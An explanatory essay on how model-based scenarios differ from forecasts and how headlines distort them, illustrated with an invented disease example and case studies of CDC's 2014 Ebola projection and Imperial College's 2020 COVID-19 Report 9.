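# Communicating uncertain model-based scenarios to policymakers without headline distortion

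## Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Scenario modelling means working out what would follow if a stated set of assumptions about the future held. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people an outbreak could kill with and without control measures, and climate scientists use it to estimate warming under different levels of emissions. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently begun to publish scenarios of what advanced systems might do. Governments want such work because they have to make decisions before anyone knows the outcome. Most people, including ministers, learn the results from a summary or a news report, which often leaves out the assumption behind a number, the range around it, or its probability. To recognise this headline distortion, readers need a few terms that modellers use more strictly than other people do.

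### The basic terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, given a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces such as technology and prices. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts" (reproduced in McGuinness Institute, 2022). A projection is a model's output under a scenario's assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen, all things considered. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, describe a forecast as unconditional and a projection as holding only if certain conditions are met. Modellers do not usually estimate how probable those conditions are. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling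 Hub for informing pandemic response*, distinguish "what will happen" from "what would happen if".

Suppose a surveyor inspects a house with a leaking roof. She assumes an average winter and no repair, estimates how much water will get in, and calculates that the bedroom ceiling will collapse in March. Her assumptions are the scenario, and the collapse in March is the projection. Her forecast is what she actually expects to happen. She might give the ceiling a 95% chance of lasting until summer, because people who pay for a survey nearly always call a roofer afterwards. This doesn't contradict her projection, which assumes no repair.

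She might also run the calculation three times, once with no repair, once with a tarpaulin over the hole and once with a new roof. These are branches, which are scenarios that share a model and differ in one assumption, here what the owner does. The branch with no repair is the unmitigated scenario. Climate researchers use a related term, baseline, for a scenario that includes policies already in force or planned but none beyond them. The IPCC (2014) describes baselines as "counterfactual constructions" and not as predictions. Researchers compare them with branches in which governments do more.

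A worst case is something else. The unmitigated scenario fixes what people do about the threat, namely nothing, whereas a worst case sets the assumptions at their most unfavourable: for the house, the wettest winter on record. A worst case can perfectly well include a repair, if the repair fails in a storm. The two get confused because the largest number in a report often comes from a branch that is both. (British officials use "reasonable worst-case scenario" more narrowly, for a severe but plausible outcome against which to size preparations.)

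Modellers often include a scenario that they are sure will not happen. In December 2020, with a COVID-19 vaccine approved and in production, American modellers still projected a future with no vaccination. Runge and colleagues explain that nobody expected that future, but the modellers needed it as a baseline for measuring the benefit of vaccinating.

The line between projection and forecast is less clear than these definitions suggest. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary for users of its climate data, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". Demographers have argued over this for decades. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in their *Introduction* to a volume on population forecasting, observe that a projection is correct by definition unless it contains an arithmetical error, but that users treat it as a forecast anyway.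 They think users are right to do so, since a demographer publishes only a few of the countless projections available and surely picks the middle one because it seems most likely. The argument is persuasive for a central projection presented without comment, but much weaker for a branch chosen for contrast, like the one without vaccines.

### Three sources of doubt

The surveyor faces three kinds of uncertainty. She may misjudge how much water each millimetre of rain brings through the hole. This is parameter uncertainty, or doubt about the values she puts in. She may also have the wrong picture of the roof, if for example the water runs along a beam and comes down over the stairs. This is structural uncertainty, and adjusting the rainfall figures would not reveal it. Finally, she does not know whether the owner will pick up the telephone.

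In epidemic models, the parameters include the speed of transmission and the effect of a given restriction. A structural error might be a missing route of transmission. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (2021) adds two further sources of uncertainty, random chance and the state of the epidemic at the start, but the main practical distinction is between parameter values and structure. According to the paper, modellers cannot examine a structural error by changing a model's inputs; they have to compare the model with independent data or with other models. That is one reason for building an ensemble, a collection of several models or runs. The IPCC (2007) considers structural uncertainty to be lower when different models and methods converge. Several models can still share the same omission, however. The same IPCC report treats human choice as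 a cause of uncertainty separate from missing information about the world.

A published range usually covers only uncertainty in the parameters and some random chance, because modellers produce it by running one model many times under one scenario. McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, did this for the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. They drew parameter values from the sets that fitted past data, let chance vary, and presented 100 simulations for each of two policies, one with restrictions on scheduled dates and one with restrictions that began when intensive care filled to a certain level. The median curves were very similar, but if hospitals had 1,500 beds, half of the simulations exceeded capacity under the scheduled policy and 70% under the reactive one. A hospital planner could learn a good deal from the spread within each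 policy, but that spread did not account for a government choosing a third policy or, because every run used the same model, for the model being wrong.

Some ranges cover only the random variation between runs of one model. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (2023) ran each scenario 50 times with different random numbers and reported the median. It did not sample the parameters, because the resulting range would have given a misleading sense of precision, and it acknowledged that a single model could not capture uncertainty about model structure. Instead, it varied parameters in separate sensitivity tests. The choice was defensible, but a reader who sees a narrow band on a chart can't tell from it that parameter uncertainty was left out. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024)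 says that models "domesticate" uncertainty, meaning that the model itself shapes which doubts appear and in what form, and that the result may not fit what policymakers need. A "95% interval" in this setting covers 95% of one model's runs under one set of assumptions, so it should not be read as a 95% chance that the real outcome will fall inside it.

### An invented example with probabilities

The following numbers are invented. Modellers project deaths from a new disease under three scenarios. Unusually, they also state how probable they think each scenario is.

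| Branch | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 5% | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| Late measures | 35% | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| Early measures | 60% | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| Expected value | | | 113,000 |

The expected value is the probability-weighted average of the three outcomes and matches none of them. It is useful for comparing the burden of the disease with that of something else, but it describes any actual future poorly. The mode, or single most likely value, is 30,000, and the median is the same because more than half of the probability is on the lowest branch. An honest summary could therefore lead with either 113,000 or 30,000, depending on the question it answers.

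The headline "500,000 deaths" omits that the figure assumes nobody acts, that the modellers give this a 5% chance, and that the other two branches, which share the remaining 95%, lead to 200,000 deaths or fewer. It also omits the figure that matters most to a minister, which is how many fewer deaths there would be with early measures than with none (470,000, if the model is right). Adding a range would not fix this, because repeated runs of the first branch might spread from 350,000 to 650,000 deaths, which still excludes both of the other branches.

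Ignoring the top branch for being improbable would be just as much a mistake, because that branch contributes 25,000 deaths to the expected value, more than the most likely branch does.

Warnings given without a probability can later look alarmist. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts how likely it was that the H5N1 bird flu virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most answered around 10%, and technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff notes in "Communicating Uncertainty" (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that this probability appeared nowhere in the extensive coverage of the virus. With an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, a 10% chance was reason enough for concern, but officials who had seemed to imply a 70% chance looked alarmist when no pandemic came.

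### Why many modellers give no branch probabilities

The longest argument over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios took place in climate research. In 2001 the IPCC reported that the world could warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century, depending on emissions and the climate's response, but gave no likelihoods. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C. The IPCC later described both sides of the controversy. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, and separately John Reilly and colleagues, argued that users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally probable. Reilly's group offered a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C instead. Arnulf Grübler, Myles Allen and others replied that no method for assigning probabilities to a century of social and economic change was well enough accepted to pass review. Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*,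 wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and stop trying to guess the likeliest. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme took a position in between, arguing that any exact scenario has a vanishingly small probability but that people can judge one cluster of similar scenarios more likely than another.

Refusing to assign probabilities to scenarios has a drawback, because users supply their own. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) tested whether specialists regard the possibilities as equally likely. They recruited 44 workshop participants who built or used emissions scenarios, divided the possible emissions of 2100 into six ranges, and asked which range in each pair was more likely and by how much, assuming mild climate policy at best. After the researchers dropped six people for inconsistent answers, the remaining 38 differed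 widely, but as a group they clearly did not treat the ranges as equally likely. Specialists therefore have views about likelihood that outsiders cannot learn from an unweighted set of scenarios. In 2025 the EDHEC Climate Institute made a similar complaint on behalf of investors, saying that they can use decades of market history to judge the severity of an ordinary financial scenario but have no such record for a climate scenario.

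Still, modellers have one good reason, unrelated to method, to withhold probabilities from a minister when the branches differ by policy: they would be predicting the minister's own decisions. Runge and colleagues note that the same factor can be a decision for one audience, such as a national health agency recommending vaccination, and an uncertainty for another, such as a hospital. A hospital manager cannot set national policy and needs to know how likely each version of it is. It seems sensible, then, to give probabilities for whatever the audience cannot control and to present its own choices as alternatives without probabilities. Modellers who want to merge their branches into a forecast need both weights and a set of branches that covers all the influential uncertainties, which three round-numbered futures rarely do.

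### The self-defeating projection

A projection is self-defeating when people act on its warning and so remove the condition on which it depended. Suppose a surveyor projects that a ceiling will fall by March if the leaking roof above it is not repaired. The owner takes fright and pays for a new roof, and in March the ceiling is still up. This doesn't show whether the surveyor was right, because with a new roof the ceiling would be up whether her calculation was good or bad.

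Governments sometimes publish projections to change people's behaviour. In spring 2020, many showed the public two curves of hospital admissions, one with social distancing and one without, to persuade people to keep apart. Gerlee, Thorén and Saxne Jöud (2024), in *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios*, argue that such a projection has served its purpose if people comply, even when the outcome is far from what it projected. They also warn that a frightening scenario may damage trust in science in the long run if modellers do not fully explain what it is based on.

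In the invented example, publication might frighten the government enough to shift the probabilities from 5%, 35% and 60% to 1%, 19% and 80%. The forecast, given as an expected value, would then fall by two fifths, from 113,000 to 67,000, even though the three projections had not changed.

Modellers can also use this as an excuse. When an alarming projection does not come true, they can say that the warning worked, and the outcome alone cannot refute them. A better test takes more effort. An epidemiologist can check afterwards which assumptions came true, then compare the actual deaths with the scenario whose assumptions came closest, or with a new model run under the real conditions. Gerlee and colleagues caution that the data for this may not exist, since nobody may have measured, for instance, the extent to which people kept their distance.

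### Forms of headline distortion

Policymakers and journalists alike generally prefer a single best-guess figure to a range, as *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (2020) observes, and modellers who supply one convey more confidence than they have. Most distortions start from that preference. With the invented disease they would look like this:

- A dropped condition: "500,000 will die", without "if nobody acts".
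- The top of a range alone: "up to 650,000 deaths", from a branch whose runs began at 350,000.
- A change of branch reported as a retraction. The government acts early, the modellers now cite 30,000, and the headline is "Scientists slash death toll", although every projection stands as it was.
- Unlike statistics compared. One article gives the most likely value, 30,000, and the next gives the expected value, 113,000, so that the estimate seems to have almost quadrupled when nothing has moved.
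- An extreme branch labelled as the expected one: "Experts expect 500,000 deaths", when the experts put the chance at 5%.

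## The 1.4 million Ebola cases projected in 2014

In the summer of 2014, an epidemic of Ebola, which spreads through the body fluids of the sick and the dead, was growing fast in West Africa. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases by the end of August. On 23 September, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's public health agency, released a projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone through its weekly bulletin. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected that if nobody stepped up the response or changed their behavior, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases.

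*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 28,610 recorded cases for the whole epidemic, including Guinea. That is about one-fiftieth of 1.4 million. The fairer comparison is with 550,000, which also leaves out unreported cases, and the recorded total is about one-nineteenth of that figure.

### The EbolaResponse spreadsheet

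CDC's model, EbolaResponse, was a Microsoft Excel workbook. It moved people in one direction through five states: susceptible, infected, incubating, infectious and recovered. Incubation averaged about six days. The infectious period was six days and included any time before a traditional burial, because mourners who wash or touch a body can catch the virus.

Meltzer and colleagues sorted infectious patients into three categories, according to how well they were kept apart from other people:

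| Where the patient is | New infections per day | New infections over six days |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Home or community setting with reduced risk and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Home without effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 |

An epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average. The control scenarios for Liberia started with 10% of patients in treatment units, 8% in safer homes or community settings, and the other 82% not isolated. With that mix, each patient infects an average of 1.5 others (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8), so each round of infections is 50% larger than the last.

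To fit the model, the team adjusted the daily risks, the share of patients in each category and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the curve matched the reported cases by eye. The model gave 1,552 cases in Liberia on 28 August, against 1,550 reported. About two weeks later it was some 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. That was a respectable result for a two-week projection, but 20 January was almost five months beyond the data. Among the paper's limitations, the team suggested that three months might be a more suitable limit for projections.

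Nothing in the status quo scenario could slow the epidemic appreciably over that period. The workbook reduced new infections as fewer people remained susceptible, but the effect was appreciable only after 40–50% of the population had caught the virus.

### What the doubling time does

If the doubling time is constant, cases multiply by 2 raised to the number of doublings. The projection ended about 118 days after its release, which is long enough for 5.9 doublings at 20 days each.

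| Doubling time | Multiplication over 118 days |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 233 |
| 20 days | 60 |
| 30 days | 15 |
| 40 days | 8 |

The projection rose from 8,000 cases on 30 September to 550,000 on 20 January, which implies a doubling time of about 18 days. Lengthening the doubling time from 20 to 30 days cuts the result to about a quarter. Reported cases were doubling every 15–20 days in Liberia and every 30–40 days in Sierra Leone, so the range for Liberia alone allowed almost a fourfold difference. Liberia, where cases were growing faster, accounted for nearly all of the projected total.

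### The correction for unreported cases

The team estimated underreporting by comparing two figures for the number of hospital beds occupied by Ebola patients in Liberia on 28 August. The model, fitted to reported cases, implied 143 beds, while experts estimated 320. The ratio is 2.2, but the published correction factor was 2.5. With that factor, the refitted model gave 367 beds, more than the experts' estimate.

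The correction factor of 2.5, based on a single day's bed count in one country, therefore raised the projection for two countries from 550,000 to 1.4 million cases. With a factor of 2.2, the projection would have been about 1.2 million. The team acknowledged that full units might have turned patients away, that under-reporting could differ between regions, and that the factor could change over time. Still, 2.5 was within the range given by the World Health Organization (WHO), which believed in late August that true cases were two to four times the reported number, as *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola* records.

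### The branches with more isolation

In the first control scenario, the share of patients in treatment units or safer settings rises to 70% by 22 December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. Each patient then infects a weighted average of 0.65 people, so cases fall about as fast as they had risen. Based on the figures in the first table, the average drops below one when just under half of patients are isolated, so fairly modest changes could have turned the epidemic around. CDC presented 70% as the level necessary to end the epidemic, but reaching that level mainly makes the decline faster.

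A second set of scenarios showed the harm from delay. In each, the share of Liberian patients in treatment units rose to 70% over 90 days, but the increase began on a different date.

| Start of the increase | Highest number of new cases a day | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 1,335 | 3,408 |
| 23 October | 4,178 | 10,646 |
| 22 November | 10,184, still rising on 20 January | 25,847 |

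These rows were more useful than the 1.4 million figure to a minister deciding whether to send help that month, because they compared decisions that were still open.

### Why the cases did not come

Almost all of the error was in Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the original projections with the cases reported by 27 December 2014. Liberia had reported 8,012 cases, against a projected 226,000. Sierra Leone had reported 9,409, more than the 7,600 projected.

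In its *Questions and Answers* (2015), CDC attributed the improvement largely to the response, crediting treatment units, community care, safe burials and changes in behaviour. These surely prevented many cases, but the dates suggest that neither the projection nor the aid that followed it played a large role. *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* puts the peak of confirmed cases in Liberia in the first week of September. CDC, which also counted probable and suspected cases, put the peak in mid-September. Both dates are earlier than the projection's release, so the projection did not cause the turning point in Liberia. Foreign aid had more time to make a difference in Sierra Leone, where confirmed cases peaked in late November, but that country had more cases than projected.

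CDC's estimates also leave much of the gap between projected and actual cases unexplained. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) noted that EbolaResponse had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October, while the actual number was 6,525. They estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases from 23 September onwards. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials together had prevented 9,097. Taken at face value, that explains a little over half of the gap. However, the estimate counts people's decisions to avoid contact with the sick as part of community care, so it does not isolate the effect of the aid.

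The evidence for behaviour change is strongest in Lofa County, once Liberia's worst-affected area. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* fitted a model to cases from June and July, then projected it forward with the actual increase in treatment beds but no change in behaviour. Half of the simulations reached 13,411 or more reported cases by 1 November. Lofa actually had four new cases in the first week of that month. A version of the model in which people gradually became more aware of Ebola fitted the data very well. This suggests that behaviour change helped, but any extra term that lets growth slow will improve the fit, whatever caused the slowdown. Some direct evidence comes from patients who had been exposed at funerals. Of those who answered the question, 65% had touched the corpse, and *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change*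 cites a significant fall in that share after October 2014, when Liberia's peak had already passed.

The assumption that cases would keep growing exponentially was weak even without a large response. Chowell and colleagues point out that national totals combined many local outbreaks that started at different times and slowed after a few rounds of infection. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Most transmission happened within families and extended families, so the virus often ran out of people nearby to infect. The district figures that showed this pattern became public only in November.

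Other modelling teams made the same mistake. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 studies and found that 18 of the 22 models that projected cases with no additional response were too high. Models that restrained growth in some way had 90% less error on average, after allowing for other differences, and each additional week of forecast horizon raised the error by 29%. The review compared published models without running them side by side, so it cannot show why growth slowed. But it suggests that the overestimates came more from the shape of the projected curve than from any single agency's inputs.

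*Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014–2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (2015) found that widely different trajectories fitted the early data about equally well. The CDC model's close fit to data through August was therefore poor evidence for its September projection of cases in January. The range from 550,000 to 1.4 million reflected only uncertainty about under-reporting, not uncertainty about the epidemic's trajectory.

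The correction factor was probably too large. By January CDC had cut it to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, partly because reporting had improved. With a factor of 1.5 for both countries, the September projection would have been 825,000 cases. But the factor doesn't explain why the projected 550,000 *reported* cases failed to appear. That error came from assuming a constant growth rate. Growth slowed because of isolation, fear, changed burials and the clustering of contacts, whose effects are much harder to separate.

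### A projection meant to prompt action

CDC was open about its purpose. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014), published with the projection, described the estimates as "a warning and a call to action" and did not guarantee their accuracy. Martin Meltzer later told Scientific American, in *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, that his team had been telling policymakers what would happen if they did nothing.

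Thomas Frieden, then CDC's director, and Inger Damon, a co-author of the projection, defend the worst-case scenarios in *Ebola in West Africa* (2015), writing that they "helped stimulate a massive global response". By March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid, nearly half of it from the United States. Chowell and colleagues criticise the early models but agree that the dire estimates were probably a catalyst for the response.

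It is plausible that the projections contributed to the increase in aid, but this is hard to establish. The September paper mentions recent commitments from the US government and international organisations, so these predate its publication. Officials may have seen the estimates earlier, however, since CDC was already using its models at the beginning of the month. Meltzer and colleagues list the modelling alongside other reasons for the increase, including a United Nations assessment of needs.

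Frieden and Damon also defend the model's accuracy. They say that, assuming urgent action, it projected 10,000–27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January, and that 8,500–24,000 occurred. They rightly use the scenario closest to what happened, but the 24,000 must include an allowance for unreported cases, as Liberia had recorded only about 8,000 by late December. The agreement also depends on which scenario with control measures is used. The one with action from 23 September projected a peak of 1,335 new cases a day in Liberia, whereas CDC put the actual peak at about 600 a week.

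Critics argue that such projections erode credibility that modellers will need later. The Economist, in *Predictions with a purpose*, accepted that the grim figures had brought in resources but expected that it would "be harder to catch the world's attention next time". It added that WHO officials were still warning of up to 10,000 new cases per week after the outbreak had begun to level off at around 1,000. A blogger at Behind the Black used the overestimates to mock climate models. Bausch and Edmunds (2018), in *Real-Time Modeling Should Be Routinely Integrated into Outbreak Response*, recall that critics attacked WHO for overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic and then for reacting too slowly to Ebola, so caution can also damage a reputation. None of these sources measures whether trust fell, but experiments have studied that question.

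CDC could probably have made its case for urgency without the 1.4 million figure. The finding that a month's delay roughly tripled the peak was just as alarming. That finding relied on the same growth assumption and might have been equally wrong, but a comparison between two starting dates is much harder to mistake for a prediction.

### How the condition travelled

Meltzer and colleagues put the condition in the same sentence as the number. They left both January figures out of their abstract, which gave totals only up to 30 September. The abstract ended by calling the higher projections "very unlikely" once the promised measures were in place. CDC's public summary, however, listed 1.4 million among its opening points, with the condition but without the remark about likelihood.

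Some early reports included the condition attached to the 1.4 million figure. On the day of release, Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* reported that 1.4 million cases could occur if efforts did not increase at all, and quoted Frieden saying that a surge could "break the back of the epidemic". Medical News Today repeated CDC's wording about conditions remaining unchanged. A writer at the blog emptywheel nevertheless complained in November that the press "had a field day" with the large number and almost missed the scenario in which the epidemic came under control.

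The condition became easier to overlook once the story was about modellers being wrong. Scientific American opened by saying that CDC had predicted up to 1.4 million infections by mid-January, and explained only in the next paragraph that the model assumed no improvement. Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted* kept the words "worst case scenario" but later referred to "doomsday prophecies".

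"Worst case" was a loose description of the September branch, which held isolation at its existing level and was therefore closer to a baseline. A worse case was easy to construct, and CDC did so in January by adding an upper bound in which 10% of the cases in isolation moved out of it every 30 days. The Economist called the September branch the "very unlikely" worst case, although the paper had called it very unlikely only on the condition that the new measures went ahead.

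CDC was not consistent either. In its January update, it called the 226,000 cases projected for Liberia the "previous forecast". The new baseline again assumed no further change in interventions or behaviour, yet CDC described it in the accompanying answers as its "best estimate" of future cases.

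## Imperial College's Report 9 and its 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through Britain, epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, a 20-page paper on ways to slow the disease (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted. Like the CDC's 1.4 million Ebola cases, these figures described a scenario the modellers did not expect to happen. A week later, the British government ordered a lockdown. Two days after that, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000, and by the next day news sites were saying he had changed his mind.

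### A simulated Britain

Ferguson's team used an individual-based model, which tracks simulated people one by one, whereas CDC's Ebola workbook only counted people in groups. Each simulated person has an age and a home, and many have a school or a workplace. The team used census and other data to set the population density of each area, the size of households and school classes, and the distances people commute. An infected person can pass on the virus in the household, at school, at work or in the wider community, where people nearby are at greater risk. In the model, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community.

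The team had developed the model for influenza and now gave it values for the new virus. They set R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. They put the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, at 0.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. The ratio rose steeply with age, from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people aged 80 and over. Of every 1,000 people infected, 44 would go to hospital, about 13 of those would need critical care, and half of those 13 would die. The team started the simulated epidemic in early January and adjusted the number of imported infections until the model matched the deaths recorded by 14 March.

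The model left out care homes, which COVID-19 was about to hit very hard, and essential workers, who would have to keep going out during a lockdown.

### Checking the scale by hand

It takes only a calculator to see whether 510,000 is a reasonable size for the unmitigated epidemic. The final-size equation gives the share of a population, z, that eventually catches a disease if nothing interrupts it:

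z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

If a share z of the population gets infected, and each infected person makes R0 random contacts close enough to transmit the virus, the average person receives R0 × z of these contacts. The chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 × z). People who receive none escape infection, so 1 − z = exp(−R0 × z). With R0 at 2.4, z is about 0.88, because exp(−2.4 × 0.88) is about 0.12. About 88% of people would therefore catch the virus, compared with 81% in Report 9.

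The simulation gives a lower share because its people do not mix at random. They spend much of their time with the same few others, so many of an infected person's contacts are with people who have already had the virus. In a household of four, the first case can infect at most three people, and if two of them catch it, only one person at home is left to infect. People also differ in how many others they meet. Those with many contacts, such as schoolchildren, tend to catch the virus early. The people still uninfected later on are disproportionately those with few contacts, who are less likely to be exposed.

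Britain had about 65 million people. If 81% of them caught the virus and 0.9% of those died, the toll would be about 474,000. That is 7% below the report's 510,000, and rounding in the fatality ratio could explain most of the gap. The values for R0 and the fatality ratio, together with the assumption that nobody would act, were therefore enough to produce an estimate close to half a million deaths, and the details of the simulation made little difference.

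But those values were uncertain, and uncertainty in the fatality ratio affected the estimated deaths much more than uncertainty in R0. The report's unmitigated total ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 across the R0 values tested. Scaling 510,000 in proportion to the fatality ratio gives about 230,000 deaths at the low end of the ratio's interval (0.4%) and 790,000 at the high end (1.4%). Ferguson and colleagues printed that interval in the caption to their table of severity estimates but did not apply it to the death estimate, so the best-known number in the report appeared without a range.

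### The branches

The report compared the unmitigated epidemic in Great Britain with two strategies, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation slows the spread but lets the epidemic run its course, with measures that last three months (four for people over 70). Suppression pushes the number of new infections per case below one and keeps the epidemic small by switching the strictest measures on and off for two years. These are the results with R0 at 2.4:

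| Branch | Measures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | None, and no voluntary change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best mitigation | Isolation of cases, quarantine of their households, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 |
| Suppression without closures | Isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| Suppression without quarantine | Isolation, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 |
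| Suppression with all four measures | Isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 |

The ranges for suppression reflect different triggers for government action, not uncertainty about the virus. The trigger is the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care each week at which the government brings in distancing and closures. With all four measures, the model projects 8,700 deaths over two years if the government acts at 60 patients a week, and 39,000 if it waits for 400. Delay is therefore as prominent in these results as in CDC's Ebola tables, and the official Covid-19 Inquiry later returned to it with its figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths. Even in the best of these outcomes, people would have to keep their distance for more than two thirds of the two years.

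Ferguson and colleagues said they thought the unmitigated scenario improbable. The results section opens with the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The word "unlikely" is on page 6, and the 510,000 figure comes at the end of the same paragraph, on page 7. The two-page summary at the front contains neither. In the introduction, the team called it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour considerably even without government orders, so they did not expect the assumption behind the 510,000 deaths to hold.

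Report 9 concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy because, even under the best mitigation policy, demand for hospital beds would exceed the emergency limits at least eightfold. This conclusion did not depend on the scenario with 510,000 deaths. The team had reached it only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain showed that earlier plans had assumed half the true demand for intensive care. They also warned that suppression might not succeed in the long run, because no country had ever kept up such disruptive measures for so long.

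### From 500,000 to 20,000

Some of the first coverage led with a figure smaller than 510,000 deaths. In the BMJ, *UK starts social distancing after new model points to 260 000 potential deaths* (Mahase, 2020) used the number for the mitigated branch, which the report's appendix gives as 257,000 to 259,000. This was a sensible choice because the half-million figure assumed no policy, while the mitigated branch resembled the plan the government was giving up, so readers could see from its figure why the policy had changed.

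On 25 March, two days into the lockdown, Ferguson gave evidence to members of Parliament by video link. He said that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. Imperial College London's *J-IDEA's Neil Ferguson tells MPs lockdown can help NHS manage coronavirus* included the condition with the claim, reporting that hospitals would be able to cope if people continued to follow strict measures. The Independent also included a condition, quoting his reference to "the current strategy being adopted now".

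Other outlets reported the difference between the new and old figures as a change of mind. TheBlaze said that Ferguson had "drastically revised his estimates", and The College Fix calculated a "96 percent decrease from the original predictions". The arithmetic is correct, but it compares deaths under a lockdown with deaths if the country did nothing. If the model was right, 96% was roughly the reduction in deaths that the lockdown would achieve.

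Both articles mentioned the restrictions but left them out of the comparison. TheBlaze wrote that the 510,000 figure had applied "if shutdown measures weren't taken", but only after telling readers that the estimates had changed.

Ferguson posted a correction on Twitter on 26 March, which ForexLive (2020) reproduced. He wrote that his evidence to Parliament concerned deaths under the "very intensive social distancing" then in force. He still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without those controls. He added that the virus now seemed slightly more transmissible than his team had thought, and that "our lethality estimates remain unchanged".

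Some outlets reported Ferguson's correction. The Washington Examiner ran the headline *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged*. The Daily Wire added a note that its original title had incorrectly suggested that Ferguson called his first model wrong, but the corrected article still included the phrase "downgraded projection given the new data and current mitigation steps". That phrase gives two reasons for a lower number, while Ferguson's correction cited only the mitigation.

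A writer at the American blog Hot Air (2020) admitted his mistake and explained how he had made it. He had read in New Scientist that the virus spread more easily than expected, which seemed to fit a rival model from Oxford in which far more people had already caught the virus than anyone realised. If so, the same number of deaths would be spread over many more infections, and the disease would be less deadly than Ferguson had assumed. This reasoning was reasonable, but it wasn't Ferguson's. The same article gave the actual explanation, which was that the government had closed the country.

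### Whether anything had changed

Anyone could have checked the retraction claim against the report. Its table of suppression policies contains 60 projections, covering three sets of measures, five triggers and four values of R0. Eighteen are for 20,000 deaths or fewer, including four with an R0 of 2.4. All eighteen involve closing schools and a trigger of no more than 200 intensive-care patients a week. So when Ferguson gave Parliament his figure, similar ones had been in print for nine days, in the same table as the 510,000.

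The Dispatch's *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction* made this argument at the time and reached the right verdict. But it said that the original report had projected 26,000 deaths or fewer with all four measures, which is true only for an R0 of 2.0, the lowest value in the report. With the report's central value of 2.4, the same policy leads to as many as 39,000 deaths. National Review, which also denied that there had been a climbdown, pointed out that the figures below 20,000 came from simulations in which the government repeatedly lifted and reimposed the lockdown, rather than ending it for good after a few weeks.

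Still, Ferguson's estimate did not come straight from the table. Reason pointed out that he now put R0 a little above 3, outside the range the report had tested. In the report, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 more than doubled deaths under the most favourable suppression policy, from 5,600 to 12,000. A further rise should have increased deaths again, yet he expected no more than 20,000. Reason suggested that he might have become more optimistic about how deadly the virus was, but he denied this. He may have thought the actual lockdown was stricter than the measures in the table, which left most people free to go to work.

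The estimate of 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic still stood. With R0 at 3, the final-size equation gives 94% infected, so that estimate would have risen slightly. Ferguson's projection for a country under strict measures probably shifted, and the forecast for Britain certainly fell, because the government had moved the country from one scenario to another. A headline saying that expected deaths had dropped would have been accurate if it had attributed the drop to the lockdown.

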